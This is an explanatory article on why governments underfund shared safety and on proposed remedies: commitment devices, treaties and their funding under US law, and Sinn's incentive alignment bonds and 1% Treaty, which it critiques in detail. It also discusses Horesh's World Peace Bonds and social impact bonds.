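# Incentive alignment bonds and treaties for steering public spending toward safety

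## Why shared safety is underfunded and how promises to fund it are made binding

Governments pay for protection against pandemics, weapons, environmental damage and dangerous artificial intelligence mostly from their own budgets, but much of the benefit goes to other countries. A laboratory that spots a new virus early, for example, also protects people in countries that didn't fund it. Economists therefore expect governments to spend less on such protection than they would if they decided together. Governments, banks and independent authors have tried or proposed various ways to close this gap, including treaties in which governments promise each other money or restraint, bonds whose payments depend on a result, spending targets for a whole alliance, and deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks its commitment. One recent proposal, Mike P. Sinn's incentive alignment bond, would raise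 money from investors for a political campaign to change government spending, and would pay them from the redirected money.

Safety in this sense means protection from disease, weapons, environmental damage and AI systems that do serious harm because people misuse them or nobody can control them. In all four cases, protection in one country also benefits others. Street lighting makes people safer too, but the town that pays for it gets nearly all the benefit. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) shows that where a country's spending helps only itself, there is no international shortfall to correct.

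### Five countries and a shared danger

Suppose five countries face the same danger, and each can spend $10 billion on safety or keep the money. Every $10 billion spent reduces the danger by an amount worth $4 billion to each of the five, including the spender. If only one country spends, the group gets $20 billion in benefits, but that country gets back only $4 billion and so loses $6 billion. If all five spend, each gets back $20 billion and so gains $10 billion.

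| Other countries that spend | Net result for a country that spends | Net result for a country that keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

Each of the five countries is better off by 6 if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. All five can work this out, so none spends, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 10 it would have had if all five had spent.

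Economists call the lower danger a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A country that benefits but leaves the cost to others is free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that if nobody contributes, there is a free rider problem but no free riding, because there is not yet any good to enjoy. The five-country game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, the standard model of such situations. Long before that model existed, around 1740, David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, since each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

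The result depends on how much each country gains when one of them spends 10. If the spender gained 11, it would go ahead alone, and the others would benefit too. If each of five countries gained less than 2, their combined gain would be less than the 10 spent, and nobody ought to spend. Between 2 and 10, spending benefits the group but leaves the spender worse off. This range widens as more countries join. With a hundred countries, spending is worthwhile for the group if each gains more than 0.1.

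Governments choose how much to spend as well as whether to spend, and Harstad's model includes both choices. Country *i* contributes *xᵢ*, all contributions add up to *X*, and the country's payoff is *aX* − (*kᵢ* + *xᵢ*)²/2, where *a* is the value of one unit of the good to each country and *kᵢ* sets how costly contributing is at the start. A country that maximizes only its own payoff contributes *a* − *kᵢ*, but the amount that is best for all *n* countries together is *na* − *kᵢ*. With five countries and *k* at zero, each therefore contributes a fifth of the amount that is best for the group.

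### Governments that change their minds

Even a country with nobody to free ride on would struggle to fund prevention over many years. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews research on this problem, known as time inconsistency, in which the plan that looks best now for a later date no longer looks best when that date arrives.

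Elections make the underfunding worse, in Harstad's account, because a party in office gets an extra benefit, Δ, from each dollar it can put into its favourite projects. Let *p* be the chance that the party holds office in a later period. If a dollar for prevention comes out of today's budget, the party gives up 1 + Δ. If it comes out of a later budget, the party gives up only 1 + *p*Δ, since another party may be in charge by then. With Δ at 1 and *p* at one half, the losses are 2 and 1.5. Each government therefore wants later governments to spend more on prevention than it is willing to spend itself, and those governments want the same of their successors. The gap grows with polarization (a larger Δ) and turnover (a smaller *p*), and disappears if the ruler is certain to stay in power.

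Voters may also discourage spending on safety. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with their votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the federal government had paid for disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, brought no votes on average, although by their estimate each dollar prevented about $15 of later damage. They offer several possible reasons. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness is mostly a public good. Relief also makes the news. The benefit of preparedness may arrive after the president has left office, and nobody can observe the damage a levee prevented.

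*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the view that voters care only about relief. Healy and Malhotra measured election results, but Gilens and colleagues asked people directly what they wanted, in national surveys in 2021 and 2023. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief. Majorities still preferred prevention when it meant higher taxes, and ballot measures to fund it passed about as often as other ballot measures.

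Both findings can be true. People may want prevention but fail to reward it because they never hear who provided it, which is the explanation Gilens and colleagues lean toward. A survey that describes a candidate's record on prevention gives people information that real campaigns tend to leave out. Either way, a politician deciding on next year's budget can expect little reward for funding prevention. But if lack of publicity is the main cause, publicizing who funded prevention could achieve some of what people hope binding promises will achieve.

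### What makes a promise binding

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise harder to break later. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, give the example of a runner who, just before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. They call a device hard if it carries a real penalty or reward, such as a savings account that cancels the interest after a missed instalment. A device is soft if breaking it brings only some embarrassment or guilt, as with an account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Their strict definition leaves out arrangements meant to influence other people. Harstad also applies the term to treaties, and governments need this wider sense because a treaty both binds a country's future governments and reassures its partners.

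Rachel's contract works only if, when she is tired and halfway round, she would still rather run than lose $1,000. Otherwise she walks and pays, and is probably worse off than if she had signed nothing. John suggests in *When Commitment Fails* that this may have happened to clients who defaulted on commitment contracts, having chosen penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. The test for governments is similar. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, cites a definition under which a policy is credible if investors expect the government to gain more by keeping it than by dropping it. Investors judge this partly by the government's record of keeping earlier promises.

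In the five-country game, keeping the money is worth 6 more than spending it, so a fine above 6 makes spending the better choice if the fine is sure to be imposed. If only half of violations are detected, the fine has to exceed 12.

No authority above governments can collect such a fine, so a treaty between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it without being compelled. One way to achieve this is through repetition. Suppose the five countries play the game every year, and the others stop spending for good once they catch a member that kept its money. Cheating gains a country 6 once and, if the others notice, loses it 10 in every later year. Applying Harstad's reasoning to these numbers, a country complies if the chance of detection is at least 0.6 × (1/δ − 1), where δ is how much the government values a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now.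 At a δ of 0.9, a detection chance of 7 percent is enough. At 0.5 it has to be 60 percent, and below 0.375 even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. A government that expects to lose the next election may well have a δ toward the lower end of this range. The threat is also hard to carry out because the four countries that stop spending hurt themselves too, and theories of why treaties end up weak start from this problem.

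Harstad finds that expecting to lose office can also make a government keener to sign a treaty that takes effect later, since the treaty will constrain its rivals. But when turnover and polarization are very high, breaking the treaty becomes tempting because the consequences fall in somebody else's term.

Some commitment devices don't rely on fines. Sprinz and Tørstad describe combining a fixed rule with a body outside everyday politics that carries it out, as when a central bank pursues an inflation target. Governments have delegated far less over climate and biodiversity, and even the European Union has never managed to set up an independent regulator for either. A country can also spend early on something that is expensive to abandon. In a laboratory game on climate policy in *Climate Policy Commitment Devices* (Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues, 2017), players extracted less of a resource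 when they had access to a costly commitment device. Dengler and colleagues take this as support for investments that lock an economy into carbon-free energy.

### A plain bond and a plain treaty

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. Suppose a government issues a ten-year bond of 100 at 5 percent. The investor lends the government 100, the principal. The government pays 5 a year, the coupon, and returns the 100 at the end of the tenth year, the bond's maturity. An investor who wants out sooner can sell the bond at the market price. If buyers start to demand a 6 percent return, perhaps because they trust the government less, the price of a newly issued bond of this kind drops to about 93. The price therefore serves as a continuously updated public estimate of how likely the government is to pay as promised, although it also moves with general interest rates.

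Resale can also change how the issuer behaves. In Kremer and Mehta's model (*Globalization and International Public Finance*, 2000), governments care about their own citizens, so they are more inclined to default when foreigners hold a large share of the debt. Easier international trading can then raise the risk of default and the cost of borrowing. This matters for any bond meant to make a government keep a promise, because the government does not choose who will own the bond later.

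An ordinary bond requires the issuer to repay its lenders but does little to restrict how it spends the money. A government pays the same interest whether it builds a vaccine plant or a stadium. Designers who want a bond to steer spending have to tie its payments to the purpose or the result of that spending.

A treaty binds governments to each other. Governments first negotiate and sign it, but signing usually signals an intention and creates few duties. A state formally accepts the obligations later, when it ratifies the treaty, typically after its legislature has agreed. Compliance may then last decades, though many treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that in the United States, the executive branch negotiates and signs, two-thirds of the Senate must approve, and the President then ratifies. The Senate can attach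 conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify. Most American international commitments are instead executive agreements, which bind without a Senate vote, or instruments with no legal force. The US Supreme Court held in 1884 that the enforcement of a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor" of the governments that are party to it.

### The budget law behind the promise

Ratifying a treaty usually does not release any money, because the legislature still has to pass a budget law. In the United States, the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", a clause the Heritage Foundation calls the cornerstone of Congress's power of the purse. The National Constitution Center points out that even a statute that sets up an agency or approves a programme does not permit spending without an appropriation.

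Even a treaty provision that requires spending has no effect in domestic law until Congress appropriates the funds, according to a line of lower-court rulings that Mulligan cites. One judge wrote in 1925 that such treaties were the supreme law of the land and yet "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". No court has settled whether Congress has a duty to provide the money. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain, while James Madison argued that it was free to refuse. If Congress refuses, the United States is still obligated to the other countries and may be in default.

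A President can promise a sum in a treaty, the Senate can approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and Congress can then appropriate much less. Congress funds many programmes one year at a time, so supporters of a ten-year pledge may have to win approval for the money ten times. A legislature has to do more to keep a spending treaty than to keep a ban, because a government can often comply with a ban by doing nothing.

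### Five questions for any design

Every arrangement for funding shared safety has to specify who pays, what counts as success, who verifies it, what a party loses if it fails, and whether a party can leave.

Shared safety is underfunded because whoever pays for it receives only part of the benefit. Bringing in donors or investors changes who pays, but investors normally want their money back with a return, so taxpayers may still end up paying later. Donor money is also fungible. If a donor gives a country money for disease surveillance, the finance ministry can move the same amount of its own money from surveillance to roads, leaving the surveillance budget no larger than before.

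A funding promise can define success as money spent or results achieved. Spending is easier to measure, but a government can meet a spending target by relabelling what it already buys. Results such as fewer infections or lower emissions are closer to the programme's purpose, but they can also improve for unrelated reasons. Analysts use the term "additionality" for the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the programme. Vague definitions can help a government evade its commitment. Sprinz and Tørstad report that ambiguity in net-zero climate targets makes it hard to hold governments to account.

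The less likely verification is to detect a broken promise, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. A government that reports on itself has a reason to overstate its compliance. Independent inspection costs money and is itself a public good, so the same countries may be slow to fund it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes penalties in general as trading one free rider problem for another, more tolerable one.

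If a promise is not kept, the loss may fall on the government, on investors or on nobody. A penalty on investors gives a finance minister a reason to keep the promise only if it also makes the government's next loan more expensive. A penalty on the government has to exceed what it gains by breaking the promise, and somebody has to be willing and able to collect it.

The right to withdraw limits every other penalty, because no country will accept a penalty of 12 for a violation if it can withdraw for a penalty of 2. But Bryan and colleagues point out that if Rachel misjudged how hard the run would be when she signed the contract, being held to it harms her. A government considering a twenty-year pledge knows even less about year twenty, and may refuse to sign if it cannot withdraw.

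## Incentive alignment bonds and the 1% Treaty

Mike P. Sinn argues in *Incentive Alignment Bonds* (2026) that public money goes to whoever lobbies hardest, so programmes worth a hundred times their cost get billions while programmes that do net harm get hundreds of billions. The bonds would raise capital to reward politicians who shift money toward the better programmes. They are meant to let investors profit, and politicians advance their careers, by funding things that benefit everyone. Sinn would use them mainly for the 1% Treaty, under which governments would move 1 percent of their military spending to clinical trials.

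These are one author's working papers, posted on Zenodo, an online repository that does not peer-review papers. No government has signed such a treaty, and there are no known sales or outside assessments of the bonds. The most specific terms appear in drafts in the project's code repository, but the drafts sometimes disagree with each other or with the papers.

### How the money would move

*PL Genesis Hackathon*, a draft script for a demonstration video, describes an issuer that sells $1 billion of bonds and spends the proceeds on a campaign for the treaty. The campaign publishes a ranking of politicians by how the spending they voted for was split between weapons and trials. A Super PAC, an American type of political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, then backs the politicians with the best scores. *Incentive Alignment Bonds* adds opportunities for politicians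 after they leave office, which the repository's notes describe as consulting contracts.

If the campaign succeeds, governments pay 1 percent of their military budgets every year into a company set up to receive the money. The company gives 10 percent to bondholders, 10 percent to the Super PAC and 80 percent to clinical trials. The Super PAC therefore gets a lasting income, which it can use to reward politicians who raise the percentage further. The draft computer code instead allots 60 percent to bondholders, 30 percent to rewarding politicians in office and 10 percent to their later careers. Since that leaves nothing for trials, this split presumably applies only to the money that does not go to them.

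Unlike the plain bond of the previous section, an incentive alignment bond (IAB) has no fixed coupon, and the holder's income depends on a revenue stream that does not exist yet. Financially, it is closer to a share in an oil exploration company than to a loan.

In *The Earth Optimization Prize*, Sinn expects bondholders to lobby and recruit voters on their own, because anything that helps the treaty raises the value of their bonds. But bondholders can free ride on each other. If someone who owns $1 million of the $1 billion issue spent $10,000 on lobbying that raised the value of the whole issue by $1 million, the total gain would be a hundred times the cost. But this bondholder would get only a thousandth of the gain, $1,000, and so lose $9,000. Only very large holders would have much reason to act alone, so the issuer would have to fund most of the political work from the $1 billion it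 collects at the start.

### PRIZE and VOTE tokens

*The Earth Optimization Prize* adds two digital tokens to the bonds. People who put money into a prize pool receive PRIZE tokens, and those who bring verified participants into the campaign receive VOTE tokens, which they can sell. According to the *Earth Optimization Prize Protocol*, a technical specification for the pool, each new participant answers yes or no on the treaty and states how they would divide money between the military and clinical trials.

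What happens to the pool depends on median healthy life years and median real income after tax. If they improve, the pool pays VOTE holders in proportion to the improvement. If they don't, depositors get their money back with interest, which makes the scheme a dominant assurance contract. The data would come from official statistics and from surveys by the project's own network.

Sinn's specification describes depositing as the best choice whatever happens. Financially, this is wrong for a depositor without VOTE tokens, who gets $100 plus interest back if the world fails to improve and nothing if it does. Such a depositor would prefer success only if they cared about the outcome or recruited people.

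The interest is also uncertain. *PL Genesis Hackathon* promises 17 percent a year from venture capital, but according to the notes on the code, the money is held in something like US Treasury bills. Over 15 years, $100 grows to about $1,050 at 17 percent and to $180 at 4 percent. Venture capital funds can also lose money, so nobody can guarantee both 17 percent interest and the return of the deposit.

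Median income and healthy life expectancy have risen over most recent 15-year periods without any treaty, so the pool could pay recruiters for progress they did not contribute to (the problem of additionality). These measures could also miss what the treaty achieves. Sinn's estimate of its benefits starts from treatments for rare diseases, and curing a disease that affects one person in 100,000 hardly changes the health of the median person.

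The prototype lacked parts of the design. According to the repository's list of gaps, the prize pool released everything at once when both measures passed a threshold, earned no interest and had no refund after 15 years. Nothing yet connected treaty revenue to bondholders. Sinn calls the current version of the plan "objectively terrible" and offers the prize partly as a way to find a better one.

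### What a 272 percent return assumes

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) puts world military spending in 2024 at $2.7 trillion. Sinn uses $2.72 trillion, 1 percent of which is $27.2 billion a year. Bondholders would get a tenth of that, $2.72 billion a year. If the bonds raised $1 billion, this would be the 272 percent annual return that *The Earth Optimization Prize* advertises.

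Investors would earn it only if every military power joined and the campaign cost just $1 billion. In *The Price of Political Change*, Sinn estimates that winning any policy change by legal means would cost at most $25 billion in the United States and $200 billion worldwide. These upper bounds include the cost of matching all opposition spending and providing other careers for the legislators affected. The table shows what bondholders would earn if they financed campaigns of that size and still received a tenth of the money. The American row uses US military spending of about $1 trillion.

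| Campaign | Money raised | Redirected each year | Bondholders' tenth | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, draft plan | $1 billion | $27.2 billion | $2.72 billion | 272% |
| United States, upper bound | $25 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 4% |
| World, upper bound | $200 billion | $27.2 billion | $2.72 billion | 1.4% |

At the upper bounds on cost, investors would earn about as much or more from government bonds, with far less risk. The true cost could be much lower, but $1 billion is 0.5% of Sinn's worldwide maximum.

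The chance of success matters as much as the cost. In the abstract of the treaty paper, Sinn considers a 1 percent chance of adoption, with a range from 0.1 to 10 percent. Suppose investors want a 10 percent annual return on risky projects, and the payments would start next year and never stop. A guaranteed $2.72 billion a year would then be worth $27.2 billion today, and a 1 percent chance of it would be worth $272 million. Investors who believed the 1 percent figure would be paying $1 billion for something worth about a quarter of that. To break even, they would need a success chance of 3.7 percent, or 9.5 percent if the payments started ten years later. At a 1 percent chance with no delay, they would need 37 percent of the redirected money instead of 10 percent.

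The draft bond contract is meant to make the purchase safer by refunding investors' principal with interest if the bond issue misses its threshold by a deadline, or if 15 years pass without any gain. The issuer can easily honour an early refund if it hasn't spent the money. After 15 years of campaigning, though, most of the money would be gone, and somebody else would have to supply the $1.8 billion owed to bondholders at 4 percent interest.

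### The investors' share of public money

Once the treaty is in force, taxpayers fund the bondholders' share. Bondholders would receive $54 billion over 20 years for an investment of $1 billion. At the $929 per patient used in Sinn's calculations, the $2.72 billion they would receive each year could pay for 2.9 million more people in trials.

Sinn's general defence is that the scheme doesn't require anyone to become less selfish, and that without investors the other $24.5 billion would stay in military budgets. On that view, the fee is worth paying if the treaty would have failed without the bonds. But if it would have passed anyway, taxpayers have given away a tenth of the money for nothing. The argument for the fee therefore depends on the bonds having caused the treaty to pass, which would be very hard to show.

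Governments would also have a reason to stop paying. By the time payments begin, investors will have already spent their money on the campaign, and a legislature could keep funding the trials without paying bondholders their tenth. In the United States, Congress would have to appropriate that tenth to people who helped finance its members' elections, possibly in a new vote every year. The same time inconsistency that makes governments neglect prevention could make them stop rewarding the investors who helped overcome it. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the bonds or demand a larger share.

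Agreeing on the price beforehand would help. In Social Policy Bonds' *Market incentives to end war*, governments and others who want peace contribute to a fund that redeems "World Peace Bonds". Those payers have consented before any investor acts, whereas an IAB investor must first get a payer to agree.

Because the payments follow the size of military budgets, investors in a scheme to move money out of armaments would also earn more as military spending grew. SIPRI reports a UN estimate that world military spending could reach $3.5 trillion to $5.2 trillion by 2030. The bondholders' tenth of 1 percent would then be worth $3.5 billion to $5.2 billion a year.

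### Where the 10.7 billion deaths come from

Sinn claims that the treaty would multiply clinical trial capacity by 12.3 and avert 10.7 billion deaths, and derives both numbers in *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*. The money would go to pragmatic trials, which cost less because they test treatments during ordinary medical care rather than in specialized centres. Sinn estimates that they cost $929 per patient, based on the American ADAPTABLE trial, compared with $41,000 for a conventional trial.

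| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in trials each year | $21.7 billion ÷ $929 | 23.4 million |
| Growth in capacity | 23.4 million ÷ 1.9 million today | 12.3 times |
| Time to find first treatments at today's rate | 6,650 diseases ÷ 15 a year | 443 years |
| Average wait for a disease | 443 ÷ 2 | 222 years |
| Reduction in the wait | 222 × (1 − 1/12.3) | 204 years |
| With earlier access to new drugs | 204 + 8.2 | 212 years |
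| Deaths averted | 150,000 a day × 338 days × 212 years | 10.7 billion |

The $21.7 billion is 80 percent of the treaty money, less $40 million in running costs, so it already excludes the shares for investors and politicians. The 8.2 years come from letting patients use a drug as trial participants once it has passed its first safety tests. The 338 days are 92.6 percent of a year, because Sinn assumes that medicine could eventually prevent 92.6 percent of deaths from disease.

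The largest error is in the last step. Sinn gets 6,650 untreated diseases by taking 95 percent of about 7,000 rare diseases. But the 150,000 daily deaths include all diseases, and most of those people die of common ones such as heart disease, stroke and cancer, which already have treatments. The calculation applies the delay for rare diseases to everybody, even though heart patients are not waiting 222 years for a first drug. If, for illustration, untreated rare diseases caused 5 percent of disease deaths, the same arithmetic would give about 540 million deaths instead of 10.7 billion.

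Even that number is based on the assumption that a first treatment prevents every preventable death from its disease. Many first treatments only slow a disease or help some patients. Sinn considers a lower share of preventable deaths and says the health benefits shrink in proportion. If the share is 25 percent, the total falls to 2.9 billion. Sinn then relies on savings of $58.6 billion a year in research costs, which don't depend on any health benefit. That is nearly all of the $60 billion that drug companies now spend on trials each year, so saving it would require cheap pragmatic trials to replace almost every conventional one.

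*The Global Survey on Human Values*, the campaign's web page, answers the objection that twelve times as many trial patients would not produce twelve times as many discoveries. It says that researchers have tested only about 32,500 of 9.5 million possible pairings of a known safe compound with a disease, and that about 30 percent of approved drugs turn out to have further uses. It also attributes the failure of 40 percent of promising drugs to cost rather than science. These are fair reasons to fund more trials, especially of old drugs that no company can patent. But the 9.5 million pairings include food ingredients, and researchers usually test the most promising pairings first, so the untested ones are probably worse on average. Rare diseases also have too few patients, which more money can't change. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,000 sufferers worldwide.

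The death toll depends little on this dispute. If discoveries grew only with the square root of capacity, they would increase 3.5 times, and the average wait would still fall by almost 160 years. The result depends mainly on the assumption that without the treaty, medicine will keep finding 15 first treatments a year for more than four centuries. According to the campaign page, data from each trial should make later trials more successful. If so, today's trials are already speeding up future discoveries, and the 443-year estimate is too long.

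The cost claims also need careful reading. Health economists count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In the trial analysis, Sinn estimates that averting one DALY would cost 84 cents, compared with $89 for bed nets, a standard example of a very cheap way to save lives. In the treaty abstract, Sinn gives 0.18 cents and calls the treaty 50,000 times better than bed nets. The smaller figure is the $1 billion cost of the campaign divided by 565 billion DALYs. It seems to leave out the cost of the trials, which would be paid for with money taken from military budgets.

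On that basis, a 1 percent chance of adoption raises the cost to 18 cents, which is why Sinn can say that the treaty beats other health programmes even if it will probably fail. If the campaign also costs $200 billion, the figure rises to $35. Lowering the chance of adoption to 0.1 percent then raises it to $354, about four times the cost of bed nets. Counting only a twentieth of the health benefit would multiply each of these figures by 20. The conclusion therefore holds if any one assumption is somewhat too optimistic, but not if several are.

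### Bribery and campaign-finance law

American law treats a job offer to a legislator very differently from a campaign advertisement. The federal bribery statute makes it a crime to corruptly promise a member of Congress anything of value to influence a vote, and courts have counted future employment as a thing of value. The statute also forbids gratuities, which are rewards for official acts given without a prior bargain. Companies often hire former legislators, but a published scheme that gives them consulting contracts because they voted for a treaty is much riskier legally, since its whole purpose is to link the reward to the vote.

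Campaign support has more protection. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, the US Supreme Court has allowed Congress to limit donations to candidates but not independent spending in their favour. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), it held that accepting a campaign contribution is extortion only if the official explicitly promised an official act in return. A Super PAC may therefore rate legislators and buy advertisements for the ones it likes, but it may not coordinate with them or give them the money. Sinn's draft script has politicians "earn campaign funding by voting for the treaty", and a legislator who agreed to that in advance would come close to making the kind of promise the Court described.

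The international design raises more legal problems. Foreign nationals may not spend money on American elections, so foreign investors could not lawfully finance the American part of the campaign. Many other democracies cap campaign spending, which leaves little room for a Super PAC. The permanent 10 percent for political work would be public money, and US law forbids using appropriated funds to lobby Congress unless Congress expressly authorizes it. Legislators would therefore have to vote openly to fund the re-election of the treaty's supporters.

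Sinn's replies are brief. *The Price of Political Change* confines its estimates to "legal democratic channels" and includes career alternatives among them. In *Optimocracy*, a related plan to fund politicians according to evidence on which policies work, Sinn writes that "Politicians still decide; the algorithm just makes ignoring evidence expensive." This partly answers the worry that an algorithm would govern, but it does not address bribery, since a bribed politician also still decides.

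Even if the IAB is legal, it could make politics worse. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, blames *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporate election spending, and other decisions for giving wealthy donors a "virtually unlimited role" in funding campaigns. In 2024, ten donors supplied nearly half of the money raised to support Donald Trump's candidacy. The IAB would use the same freedom to spend for a purpose many people like, but it would also give donors a contractual share of the public money they helped to redirect.

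### Who decides what is good for society

The scheme depends on scoring politicians, and Sinn's documents describe several ways to do it. *Incentive Alignment Bonds* proposes rewarding politicians for funding programmes with a high net value to society. In *Optimocracy*, software compares thousands of jurisdictions to find the policies that predict higher median income and more healthy years, then scores politicians by how closely they agree with the results. The video script also has a Citizen Alignment Score, which measures how closely a politician's votes match what citizens want. Citizens choose between pairs of budget priorities, and a standard mathematical method turns their choices into a weight for each priority.

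Citizens' preferences and the software's findings can conflict. If most citizens want more police and the software finds that preschools do more to raise incomes, a vote for more police raises one score and lowers another. Somebody has to choose between the scores, and tens of millions of dollars in campaign support may depend on that choice.

Comparisons between jurisdictions also depend on the analyst's choices. Places that adopt a policy differ from places that don't in wealth, institutions and much else, and analysts who adjust for this in different ways often reach different answers. Under the IAB, the scorer would also work for a campaign whose investors profit from one result. An independent body could do the scoring instead, but the two sides would then have a reason to fight over who appoints it.

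### Rival lobbies and countries that stay out

The bonds could also serve harmful causes. Any group that can turn public spending into private income could sell bonds, back friendly legislators and pay investors from that income. Arms manufacturers would have an immediate motive to do so. If the treaty took all of its $27.2 billion from military contracts with a profit margin of 10 percent, the industry would lose $2.72 billion in profit a year, which equals the bondholders' potential gain. Both sides could then justify spending about the same amount, but the industry already has lobbyists, as well as factories in many legislators' districts.

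*The Price of Political Change* addresses this point by budgeting enough to match all opposing money. But opponents can respond by spending more, so the price isn't fixed in advance. Political scientists also disagree about how much campaign money changes legislators' votes. If it changes few votes, even the largest budget Sinn has estimated may not be enough to secure the treaty.

Between countries, the treaty faces the problem of the five-country game. A government that stays out keeps its whole military budget, and its citizens can still take the drugs that the trials discover. Sinn's script gives another diagnosis, "pluralistic ignorance", in which everybody wants the treaty but wrongly believes that others don't. If so, publishing the number of supporters could help a lot by reassuring governments that refuse only because they expect to be alone. It would not sway a government that prefers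 to free ride.

A country that cuts its military spending can become less safe if a rival refuses to do the same. Ordinary public goods don't raise this fear, but earlier plans to shift money out of arms budgets did. A cut of 1 percent is small, and if every country made it, the balance of power would stay roughly the same. Yet governments are increasing their military spending. Even the low end of the UN estimate that SIPRI cites implies growth of almost 30 percent between 2024 and 2030, and NATO members have endorsed much higher spending targets.

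That growth would also make the treaty easy to evade. A finance ministry could pay its 1 percent and then raise the military budget by the same amount. It could also cut what it already spends on medicine. *The Global Survey on Human Values* puts governments' current spending on clinical trials at $4.5 billion a year, so if they withdrew all of it, $21.8 billion of treaty funding would add a net $17.3 billion. Inspectors would need to examine whole budgets, including secret military ones, to know how much money had moved.

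### Contracts that politicians offer themselves

The economist Hans Gersbach has proposed incentive contracts that candidates would offer to voters during the campaign, tying their own rewards, or their right to stand for re-election, to results measured later. A candidate might promise, for example, not to run again unless a flood-protection programme met its target. Politicians would use these contracts to commit themselves, whereas an outside group would use an IAB to try to change a politician's mind.

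In *Clean Politician Bonds*, Hanson suggests a simpler way to encourage honesty: a candidate would post a $1 million bond that goes to anyone who proves the candidate guilty of lies, bribes or other cheating. "Bond" here means a deposit the candidate can lose, and the chance to win it gives outsiders a reason to investigate. Sinn's proposal instead sends money to politicians who vote as investors hope.

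Both alternatives avoid the worst legal problem of the IAB, because the terms are public before the election and no investor gains a claim on the treasury. They still need a trusted judge. A contract tied to a long-term result must also stay in force for years after the politician leaves office. Because only one country's voters accept the contract, it rewards what they want. It can help with short-sighted budgets but gives a politician little reason to spend money on foreigners' safety.

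## Social impact bonds and the sovereign bonds of Chile and Uruguay

Investors in an incentive alignment bond would profit when a government changes its budget, whereas holders of the social policy bonds proposed by the economist Ronnie Horesh would profit only when a social problem shrinks. A government or a group of donors names a goal, such as a lower crime rate, and promises to buy back each bond for a fixed sum once society reaches it. Holders can pursue the goal however they like. The bonds pay no interest and have no set maturity, so holders earn more per year the sooner society reaches the goal.

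Horesh's World Peace Bonds apply the idea to war. In an example on the website Social Policy Bonds, the backers promise to pay $1 billion per bond once independent bodies certify that deaths and injuries from war have fallen to a very low level and stayed there. A buyer who paid $100 million at auction would then make a profit of 900 percent. If the backers sold a hundred bonds at that price, they would collect $10 billion and later pay out $100 billion, for a net cost of $90 billion.

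### Why the bonds should reach the cheapest peacemaker

Holders can sell the bonds at any time, and Horesh relies on this to bring in whoever can advance the goal most cheaply. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of peace, so that, ignoring interest, the hundred bonds together are worth $10 billion. Two organisations know how to raise the chance to 30 percent, which would make the bonds worth $30 billion. The first would have to spend $15 billion on the work and the second only $5 billion, so the first can offer up to $15 billion for the bonds and the second up to $25 billion. The second outbids the first, and the old holders profit by selling to it. If a still better organisation turns up ten years later, it can buy the bonds in turn, whereas a ministry that hires a contractor has to guess at the start who will do the job best.

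The sale may fail if the holders learn of the buyer's plans beforehand. Each would then want $300 million per bond, the price after the buyer has done its work, and a buyer who paid that would lose the whole $5 billion. A small holder does best by keeping its bonds while somebody else pays for peace. Horesh expects falling prices to solve this, because if passive investors held most of the bonds, peace would become more remote and they would lose money until they sold to someone active. That is more likely to work if a buyer can build up a large stake before anyone notices.

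Horesh would also welcome governments at war and militant groups as bondholders, because they could profit by ceasing to fight. But such a group could start fighting to push down the bonds' price, buy them and then stop.

Horesh prefers goals that take decades. If bonds issued in 1950 had required ten years of peace, holders could have profited while the nuclear arsenals grew. If the bonds had required fifty years, their price would have collapsed before and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so holders would have had a reason to reduce tensions earlier. But distant payments are worth little today. An investor who wants 10 percent a year would pay only $8.5 million for a certain $1 billion in fifty years. All hundred bonds would then be worth $850 million, a small amount to fund efforts to end war.

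Horesh's argument that backers needn't know beforehand what peace will cost also fails because it ignores interest. Horesh says that if backers issued a thousand bonds instead of a hundred, investors would bid $910 million for each, and the net cost would still be $90 billion. But even if peace came in twenty years, someone who paid $910 million would earn about half a percent a year. Investors would therefore bid much less, which would raise the backers' net cost well above $90 billion.

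Any bond of this kind depends on its statistics. In *Relying on metrics* (2026), Horesh accepts Campbell's Law, the principle that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Horesh proposes targeting broad outcomes that matter in themselves, since governments already guide policy with narrower numbers such as GDP. Deaths in war are one such outcome, although the people fighting often have reasons to hide them.

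### The social impact bond in practice

Since 2010 governments have used social impact bonds, which are smaller in scope than World Peace Bonds, which nobody has issued. An investor pays a service provider, usually a charity, to run a programme, and an independent evaluator measures the results. The government repays the investor with a return if the programme reaches its target, but the investor often gets nothing if it fails. In a development impact bond, a donor usually repays the investor instead of the government doing so.

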